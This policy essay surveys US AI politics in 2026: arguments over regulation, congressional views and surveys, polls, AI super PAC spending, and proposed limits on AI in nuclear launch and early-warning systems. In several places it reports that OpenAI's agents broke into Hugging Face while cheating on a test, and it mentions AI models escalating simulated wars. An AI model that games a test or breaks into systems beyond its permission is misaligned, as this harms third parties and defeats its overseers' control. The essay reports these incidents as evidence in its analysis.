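The administration argues against new rules by saying that the government can already punish companies that do harm, that new rules would slow the United States down, and that the executives who ask for limits have motives of their own.

The best evidence for the first part is that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to two Anthropic models. The department needed no new law and acted much faster than Congress would have. A Trump supporter could say that this is what a strong president provides, and that a law written in 2026 would probably fit the models of 2028 badly. The difficulties with the Sanders-Casar definitions lend that some support.

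The Justice Department is less well equipped because it can enforce only the laws Congress has passed. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only when somebody intentionally gets into a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while cheating on a test. If nobody at OpenAI wanted them to, a prosecutor would have to argue that the agents' intentions count as the company's, and it is far from clear that a court would agree. A case would be easier to bring if executives had lied to investors about safety, since that is ordinary fraud.

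Prosecution comes after the harm, and the Justice Department has no general power to make a company test a model or hold back a release because the model might be dangerous. For most products that is tolerable, because the threat of punishment makes companies careful and victims can be compensated. Prosecution works much less well for a disaster on the scale that worries Sanders, after which there might be no court to hear the case. Trump's reliance on the department therefore makes sense only if AI's dangers are ordinary, or if they will first appear in accidents small enough to learn from.

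A president can act as the guardrail only if he knows what is happening. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face break-in, and neither the June order nor the accord requires a company to tell the government about the next one. Trump will also leave office, so anyone who trusts him with this power has to trust his successors with it too. If one of them were weaker or less interested, there would be few other safeguards.

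The second part of the case is that rules cause delay. The government's own testers think American models lead by roughly eight months. The 90-day review in the May draft would have equaled more than a third of that lead, and the 30 days in the signed order equal about an eighth. But the delay would not build up from one model to the next unless the reviews also slowed the research. The security agencies would also get each model before customers did, which would help in any military contest with China. On these numbers, the longer review would have been a real drawback, though hardly a decisive one, and the 30-day version causes so little delay that it is hard to see why it had to be voluntary.

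In Paris, Vance voiced suspicion about the motives of companies that ask for safety rules. That suspicion now falls mostly on Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman". A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market flotation described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This apparent contradiction is weak evidence of what executives believe, because companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later sue them for leaving one out.

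The suspicion is reasonable, and it applies equally to people who oppose rules. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Huang, who sat beside Trump at the lunch, sells the chips everybody needs to go faster. Knowing who benefits from an argument is a reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't show whether models will do what people want. The break-ins are better evidence on that question, and the companies had no obvious commercial reason to invent them.

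### Where other officials sound different

The Next Web described the weeks before the June order as an internal conflict over "how aggressively to regulate the technology", without naming the two sides. Vance and Bessent both sound more careful than Trump, but it is hard to show that either disagrees with him. Even in Paris, Vance did not dismiss safety concerns altogether, let alone call them a hoax. Bessent fears China getting ahead, but he was discussing guardrails with Chinese officials in May, which suggests he thinks the danger is real. Trump's speech at the UN doesn't rule out such talks, since an understanding between two governments is different from international supervision.

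The 2025 AI Action Plan also treats some dangers as serious, particularly biological weapons. But a national policy framework that the White House proposed in 2026 would promote innovation "without new regulatory bodies", according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

Trump is sometimes more cautious about AI than others in his administration. After the lunch on 29 September, he told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, which sounds a lot like a new regulatory body. The board would be a bigger step than the accord if it could overrule a company, but a fairly small one if it could only give advice.

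## How common is each view in Congress, and what do voters and donors want?

Almost every view of AI has at least one supporter among the 535 voting members of Congress. Several people have tried to count how many members hold each view, mostly with help from AI models. Their counts suggest that more members have cared about competition with China than about losing control of AI, though concern about catastrophe seems to have spread during 2026.

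### An AI-assisted survey of every member

In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe spent a few hundred dollars trying to assess what every member of Congress had said about AI, for *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026). Roe used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how concerned they were about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. Roe plotted these scores against left-right ratings from the website GovTrack.

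Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Of the rest, about 20 took AGI seriously, with no obvious party split. The members most worried about humanity were mostly Democrats. Members of both parties often talked about China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus only on it.

Roe lists 21 members who take AGI seriously, with a short note on each. Sorting those notes by party gives this:

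| | At least some concern about safety | Mainly or only the race with China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats and Sanders | 10 | 1 |
| Republicans | 4 | 6 |

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to take AGI seriously, but they draw different conclusions. If party made no difference, a split this lopsided in their conclusions would occur about 2% of the time. But the notes are vague in places (one Republican is "maybe safety-pilled"), and reclassifying a couple of members would weaken the pattern a lot.

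The scores are noisy, as Roe says. To reduce the noise, the scoring program averages GPT-4o's possible answers, weighted by their probability. If the model gives a 60% chance to a score of 90 and a 40% chance to a score of 30, the member gets 66. That looks like a moderate position, but it is an average of two very different readings. Roe spot-checked some scores and found them reasonable.

The survey also covers only public statements, which may not match a member's votes, and it is now dated. Roe finished it before Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 21 do not include Greg Casar, Maxwell Frost or Eli Crane, who have all since voiced serious fears about AI.

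### What a China score means

On Roe's China scale, a member scores 0 if they don't mention China when discussing AI or consider China irrelevant. They score 50 if China is one of several motives, and 100 if it is the only motive and they treat the race as a serious concern.

Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the United States falls behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". That deserves something close to 100, perhaps 95, because she at least admits that other risks exist. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said he did not "want to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously". Beyer was talking about AGI and did not mention China, so the statement scores 0. (GPT-4o scored everything Claude had found on a member, so one sentence only illustrates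 the method.)

A low score can mean that a member has thought about China and dismissed it, or that the subject never came up. High scores are ambiguous too, because Sanders wants a treaty with China and Brian Mast wants to keep American chips out of the country, yet both would score points for mentioning it. Roe's finding that both parties talk about China is good evidence that China shapes the debate, but weaker evidence that both parties want to race China.

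### Newer counts

Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard, published in September 2026, also uses voting records and bill sponsorships. Republicans average 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, where a higher score means more support for building them, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). On national security, which includes competition with China, the averages are 4.4 and 3.9. The parties differ by 1.67 points on data centres but only 0.5 on national security. A second *Media Monitor* (2026) report says Newsweek also found that national security drives support for an aggressive AI build-out more than any other issue.

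The most recent count, Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026), found that 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress have made statements that take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked almost every senator but fewer House members, so the Senate figure is more reliable. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, gets an A. He wants to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

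Roe's count of 21 worried members and Amram's count of 162 ten months later measure different things. Roe counted people who take AGI seriously, while Amram counted anyone with an A or a B for statements about catastrophe, in a newly elected Congress. Some of the increase is probably real, though. In September Ted Cruz, whose committee hearings have prominently featured the race argument, was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that the bill was largely a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction.

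Counting bills is less useful because the total includes bills to help the industry grow as well as bills to regulate it. Members had introduced dozens by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Counting cosponsors is more informative, and the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill has attracted only one from the Senate commerce committee. Some of Amram's 42 senators may prefer a different bill, but many of them have so far only made statements.

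### Where senators got their ideas

Counts show how often members mention China or catastrophe, but not how those ideas spread. Leach (2026) studied that question in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, using the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the 15 hours of testimony by theme, in passages of about three lines. Ten of the witnesses came from the technology industry, but the paper gives two totals for the number of witnesses, 21 and 16.

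Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies are building technology that serves the country's culture, values and interests, which Leach calls "AI nationalism".

AI nationalism overlaps with the race argument, but it also covers how Congress should regulate. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects fake media, warned senators against China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. An Nvidia scientist told them to weigh security concerns against keeping the American lead. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said China insisted that its AI reinforce Communist Party values, and asked how to "promote AI that reinforces and strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy". All three spoke in 2023, when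 Democrats controlled the Senate, so the idea is older than the second Trump administration and not particularly Republican.

At one hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Blumenthal also said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", because companies were in a gold rush. Two years later, he cosponsored the testing bill with Hawley.

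Leach does not report how many statements fell under each theme, so the paper cannot show that AI nationalism was more common than, say, fear of job losses. The paper is also openly critical of the industry, and some of its interpretations are strained, such as treating Blumenthal's remark that AI is "a form of expression" as nationalism. The influence could also run from senators to witnesses, since a witness who wants to persuade senators will bring up China if they already worry about it.

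Speakers discussed catastrophe less in at least one later hearing. In *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, a commentator on the web forum LessWrong noted "almost zero mentions of any catastrophic risks" when Altman testified again, and thought senators greatly overstated China's competitiveness. The commentator strongly disagreed with most of what was said, so this is only a critic's impression.

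### What voters say about the danger

In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks this down into 17% who called it "almost certain", 20% who called the risk "significant" and 26% who called it moderate. The share who saw at least a moderate risk was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. Public First, a London polling firm, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The poll took place within days of Coxon's resignation, which may have raised the numbers.

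Polls about AI's threat to humanity give very different results depending on their wording. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These results are compatible, because someone can be concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely. "Moderate risk" is especially hard to interpret, since it might mean 5% to one person and 30% to another. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

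In most polls, Americans want more caution. In Politico's, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and favoured a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. Support for a pause was 58% among Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In the same poll, eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

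The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, before the incidents of the summer, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. That included majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

### Would voters give up the American lead?

Politico's poll asked about the trade-off that politicians argue about, which polls that ask only about danger leave out. It found that 43% of respondents would accept the United States falling behind other countries for the sake of safer AI, while 37% would take risks to keep the lead. These figures come from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language story from a Russian state news agency, which might have a motive to report that Americans would give up their lead. The story's other numbers match those in The Express Tribune, so these are probably accurate too.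 With this sample size, a six-point gap is a little more than chance would usually produce.

The other available figure comes from an older RAND survey, conducted in the spring of 2025. According to Mollenkamp, who does not give the sample size, 37% of respondents called American leadership in AI "critical". Many of the other 63% may have thought it important but chosen a milder word. Still, voters look fairly evenly divided on the race, whereas Newsweek's scores suggest that most members of both parties in Congress are keen to compete.

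Members face little electoral risk from this difference because few people vote on AI. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put it among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, while about 2% thought it likely and did. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says AI is now "one of the top issues — if not the top issue" when he talks to voters at home, LaCasse reports. That may well be true of the people he meets, but constituents who seek out a former physicist interested in AI are not a random sample. Opinion could also have changed between June and September.

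Neither party has much of an advantage with voters on AI. Mollenkamp cites a late-winter NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 20% trusted Republicans to handle AI well, 19% trusted Democrats and 33% trusted neither.

That could change if worry about AI becomes partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but is 44% among conservatives. Democrats who warn about AI therefore have a growing audience in their party's base, while Republicans do not.

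### Who paid for what in 2026

Donors had more specific aims than voters did. Most of their money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

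| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

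This Public First is unrelated to the polling firm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's millions went to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money pay for election campaigns. The table also simplifies OpenAI's position. In September the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, while its president was among the biggest donors to a network that wants light regulation. A single federal law could serve both aims by setting some requirements and overriding stricter state ones.

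Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores. Stan's figures for the race total over $23 million. This spending fits the purpose Stan described in July in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, which was to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

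The model for this was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties. A network like that can influence legislation without winning many races. A legislator in Ohio might drop an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores, for example, and the election results would not show that effect.

### What the results show

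Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost in June. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also supports regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and didn't get the result it wanted. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

After that, the industry mostly avoided competitive races. Sledge found in an analysis for The Intercept that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for limits on political money, thought the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group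 says this broke disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept.

The most that either network spent on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". However, Democrats won control of Congress that year, and most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, including Public First's own. Many of them would probably have lost even if no AI money had been spent.

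The wins are just as hard to interpret, because Leading the Future spent its roughly $10 million on the general election mostly in safe seats, where the favored party's candidate usually wins anyway. A donor who gives there is more likely to be buying goodwill with a future member of Congress than trying to change the result. Measuring the money's effect on votes would require many similar close races, some with AI spending and some without, and there were too few in 2026.

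Despite several million dollars in support, one candidate lost to an opponent who had made data centres an issue. In the same election, voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure. In October, before the vote, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Legislators thinking of sponsoring an AI bill may still fear that money, with some reason, because Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice.

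## Why do politicians link AI to nuclear war, and what have they done about it?

Members of Congress who disagree about data centres, chips and superintelligence mostly agree that a machine should never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. In June 2026 the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee added a ban on such launches to its annual defence bill, largely following a Democratic proposal. Politicians have done much less about AI that informs the people who make launch decisions, although the command in charge of American nuclear weapons already uses AI to interpret data.

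### Launching by mistake and deciding by mistake

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radars track the missile. Officers judge whether the warning is real and brief the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president picks from plans the military has prepared, and crews check the coded order before they launch. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the president might have only a few minutes to choose.

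Politicians mostly talk about the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in 2023 that "humans hold the power alone to command, control, and launch nuclear weapons" and that the country must keep it that way (MeriTalk, 2023). Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, wants to make sure "a human is on the switch".

AI could also do harm before anyone orders a launch. A program might mistake something harmless for a missile, give the president a confident summary that leaves out the officers' doubts, or speed everything up so much that nobody has time to question it. A ban on launches by machines would not help, because a person would still give the order. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns to limit nuclear weapons, warned in July 2026 that the speed AI makes possible could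 endanger human oversight of key decisions and of "the plans that support them". His speech, which the association published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), also quotes two heads of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

Both commanders see AI as an advantage, though neither was talking about letting it launch nuclear weapons in the remarks quoted here. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton said that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", and saw potential for combining conventional and nuclear forces more effectively. His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse "vast data streams".

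The officers have a reasonable case that the president could have more time to think if software can sort radar and satellite data in seconds instead of minutes. Kimball replies that faster processing allows a "higher operational tempo", so commanders may use the time they save to move faster. Who is right depends on how the armed forces use the software, which the public knows little about.

A recent conventional strike shows how a targeting system can fail even with people involved. On the first day of the American war with Iran in 2026, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed old information in Maven, the targeting program, because the school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. He wrote that people had failed to update a database, and others had "built a system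 fast enough to make that failure lethal". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the strike and Baker's argument. This is only one writer's explanation of the attack, but a nuclear planner could also be using an outdated database.

### AI as the nuclear weapon

Politicians also compare AI itself to a nuclear weapon. When the US-China Commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, it was thinking of a race to build something decisive before a rival does. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms in their superintelligence ban to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They see the technology as too dangerous for private companies to own.

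AI and nuclear weapons could both kill enormous numbers of people, and both depend on materials that few countries can make, advanced chips for AI and enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Unlike a warhead, though, an AI model can be useful in a hospital and can be copied onto a cheap drive.

A law that kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions would not stop a terrorist from asking a model for help with a bomb, or make a superintelligence easier to control.

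### From a Pentagon policy to an act of Congress

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy under President Biden, promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this broader than most of what came later, because early warning informs the president's decision. But the review is only a policy, which the armed forces follow until an administration replaces it, and no court will enforce it. Being "in the loop" is also a low standard, since an officer who reads a warning off a screen and passes it on would arguably meet it.

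In April 2023 Markey and three members of the House, the Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck, tried to turn the policy into law. Their Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have banned the use of federal money for a launch by an automated system without "meaningful human control", according to MeriTalk. A spending ban is stronger than a policy because officials who spend money that Congress has withheld break a separate federal law. Buck called using AI to deploy nuclear weapons without a human chain of command "reckless, dangerous", but said that other military uses of AI could be appropriate. The bill, which did not pass, would have bound the whole federal government, but it was narrower than the policy because it covered only launches.

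Lieu and Markey had more success with section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. By their description, the section says that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", or the principle of keeping a human in the loop when the country uses nuclear weapons. They say that the United States "already requires" this, which slightly overstates it, because "should" is the language of a policy statement and their description mentions no penalty or spending ban. The section is harder to undo than the 2022 review, since only Congress can repeal it, but it does not say how much an early-warning system may rely on AI before that reliance compromises a safeguard. In 2026 several members of Congress introduced bills to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, so they evidently didn't think the section had settled the matter.

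### What Biden and Xi said, and the vote at the UN

A month before section 1638 became law, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement isn't a treaty. The two governments put out separate accounts of the meeting and set up no way to check on each other. The statement doesn't bind Trump or Xi, though either would find it embarrassing to contradict it in public. It also covers only "the decision", so a country could use AI to detect an attack, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response, and still say that a human had decided.

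In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep those systems under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it, even though General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are non-binding recommendations.

The American vote looks odd because the resolution asked for something close to existing American policy. The resolution's scope probably explains the vote better than any wish to let machines launch nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states don't like other countries discussing how their command systems work, and the United States was already using AI for some of the work that supports those systems. Biden could promise human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons without giving up that use of AI or opening the command systems to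 international discussion.

### The bills of 2026

Militaries were already using AI in war by early 2026. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and again on the first day of the Iran war. The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions two other reasons for concern: Israel's reported use of an AI targeting system in Gaza, and studies in which AI models escalated simulated wars.

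Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March, and three more Democratic senators introduced bills in the first days of June. Each of the four bills would bind the Pentagon if Congress passed it. But on 5 June Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

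| Sponsor | What the bill does about nuclear weapons | Does it reach warning and advice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elissa Slotkin, Michigan | Bans AI from launching or detonating them | Apparently not |
| Kirsten Gillibrand, New York | Puts AI for nuclear targeting or launch under special controls; also described as a ban | Partly, at the defence secretary's discretion |
| Mark Kelly, Arizona | Has no nuclear clause | Only as part of general rules on military AI |
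| Adam Schiff, California | Forbids using AI to remove humans from the president's nuclear decisions | Yes, for actions "critical to informing" the president |

"We must win the AI race against China," Senator Elissa Slotkin said, adding that winning would require limits on the Pentagon's use of AI. Her office's release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), describes a bill under which the launch decision "rests solely with the Commander-in-Chief". The limits would apply from development and testing through monitoring after deployment. This is useful because an engineer can design out an automatic launch much more easily than an officer can stop one.

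Schiff's bill borrows the language of the 2022 policy almost word for word. It forbids any use of AI whose "intent, purpose, or outcome" is to take people out of the president's process for deciding on nuclear weapons. Because of the word "outcome", the ban would also cover a system that cut people out by accident. The bill still allows AI to do nearly all of the analysis, so long as a person remains somewhere in the process.

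Gillibrand said that Congress must act "not to stifle technological progress, but to establish clear rules of the road". Her U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is the most specific about what the human must be able to do. Under the bill, AI may support analysis and recommendations but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment". The person in charge must have training in the system's weaknesses, the "practical ability" to override it and, "to the extent technically feasible", the information needed to understand why it gave an important answer. The exception for technical feasibility could be large, because even the companies that build frontier models cannot fully explain their models' answers.

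Her bill classes AI that selects nuclear targets, or launches or detonates a weapon, as "high-consequence". The Pentagon could not deploy a high-consequence system until an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved it in writing, after realistic tests and a legal review. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. In "extraordinary circumstances", which would certainly include a nuclear crisis, the secretary could instead tell Congress up to 48 hours after the system went into use.

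The definition of "high-consequence" also mentions NC3 in general and decision support in "time-sensitive operations", which is a fair description of early warning. But the only nuclear systems the bill requires the secretary to put in this category are those used for targeting and launch. It could therefore be up to the secretary whether the controls covered a program that interprets radar data.

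Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, wrote about the use of force in general. The U.S. Senate text of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require the Pentagon to design systems that let commanders understand what a weapon is doing, step in and stop it. This requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable", and in several places only "when appropriate given system design". Kelly's bill would also set up a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on those aviation regulators use. Such a record could be especially useful for nuclear warning systems, where lessons have to come from near misses because an actual failure could be catastrophic.

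### What the defence bill contains

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so senators who want a rule for the Pentagon try to put it in that act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 act on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would categorically forbid the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

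The association adds that Gillibrand's bill would ban AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee's draft would not. Under the draft, AI could recommend targets and weapons as long as a person made the decision to launch. The draft would not ban AI in early warning either.

The wording may be weak even on launches. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If that condition applied to nuclear weapons too, the ban would only require some human judgment. The Arms Control Association reads the nuclear ban as having no such condition, which would make it much stronger.

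Most of the AI language in the U.S. Senate's text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons. The text also includes large parts of Kelly's bill. The Reed-Coons bill makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence" as far as practicable, under rigorous human oversight. The committee would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that these systems work as expected against a determined enemy. The office might struggle to do so, because the administration has asked Congress to cut its budget by two-thirds.

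The draft also keeps some of the time pressure that makes fast AI attractive. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) lists a provision that reinforces an existing ban on lowering the alert level of land-based missiles or deploying fewer than 400 of them. These missiles sit in silos whose locations an enemy knows, so a president who believed an attack was coming might feel pressure to launch them before they were destroyed. Supporters of high alert think it deters an attack. But more time to decide would give people a better chance of catching a machine's mistake, and the senators who wrote the AI rules did not connect them to missile alert levels.

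The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9. Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly voted against it, though not necessarily because of its AI rules. Kelly said he opposed the bill because it would spend $1.15 trillion and because Trump had defied Congress by going to war with Iran.

The House passed its own version on 22 July. The full Senate still hadn't passed one by mid-October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House version with the Senate committee's draft. On 8 December the committee's leaders published a compromise text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described as a product of both versions. The committee's brief announcement does not mention AI or nuclear launches, so the June draft is evidence of what the committee wanted, but not of what will become law. Section 1638 remains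 the main statute on the subject until both chambers pass the compromise and the president signs it.

If the June wording becomes law, it will bind the Defense Department whatever Trump's revised directive says, but it won't limit the president. All of these American texts try to ensure that a human decides, but none requires a second person to agree, so the president could still order a launch alone.

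### The letter to Trump

Lieu and Markey wrote to Trump on 15 September 2026, about a week before he was due to meet Xi. They asked him to get China to commit to "the same principle that the United States already follows", and said his involvement was critical to making sure AI "doesn't accidentally or intentionally cause a preventable nuclear disaster". IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026), which quotes the letter at length, notes that the two lawmakers did not accuse China of letting AI launch weapons or discuss how its launch systems work.

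The letter is not binding, and Xi had already affirmed much the same principle with Biden two years earlier. Asking again still had some point, because a promise to Trump would show that the commitment had survived the change of president. Trump and Xi later discussed human control of military AI in November.

A promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons would be nearly impossible to verify, since no country will let its rival inspect the software in its command bunkers. Both countries might keep the promise anyway, because neither leader has an obvious reason to give a machine his most important power. For the same reason, Xi would give up very little by promising. Lieu and Markey could have asked for something more valuable, such as an exchange of information about how each country tests the AI in its warning systems, but generals on both sides would be much less willing to accept that.

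## What does the evidence say about AI and nuclear escalation?

There is little direct evidence about how AI might help start a nuclear war, since no two nuclear powers have ever fought one. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a survey of 85 experts, most of whom thought that technologies such as AI make accidental escalation more likely. Other evidence comes from past near misses and a growing number of experiments.

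### Would an AI adviser have helped Petrov?

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a computer error and did not report the warning to his superiors as an attack. He later said that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he thought the United States would start a war with far more. Sunlight on clouds had apparently registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket flames.

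A false warning causes a war only if a sensor misreads something, an officer believes the warning, and a leader with a few minutes to decide fires before the supposed missiles land. Petrov didn't believe the warning he received. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had, because his superiors might have doubted it too.

A program that compared the satellite data with radar might well have recognised the mistake. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* argues that AI's skill at recognising patterns could help to tell real attacks from false alarms. But a program has to learn the patterns from examples. The Soviet satellites were fairly new in 1983, so there would have been few examples of odd reflections. Even now there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack on that scale, and Schwartz and Horowitz think the shortage of data makes machine learning riskier here than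 in other fields.

An AI adviser that relied on the satellites alone would have repeated their false alarm, perhaps with a high confidence score. The worry is that automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much, would lead the next officer in Petrov's position to believe such a warning.

A language model might have come up with Petrov's own argument about the five missiles. This is hard to test now, because today's large models have almost certainly been trained on text about him, and one that gives the right answer about 1983 may only be repeating it. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a similar problem in wargames about Napoleon, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

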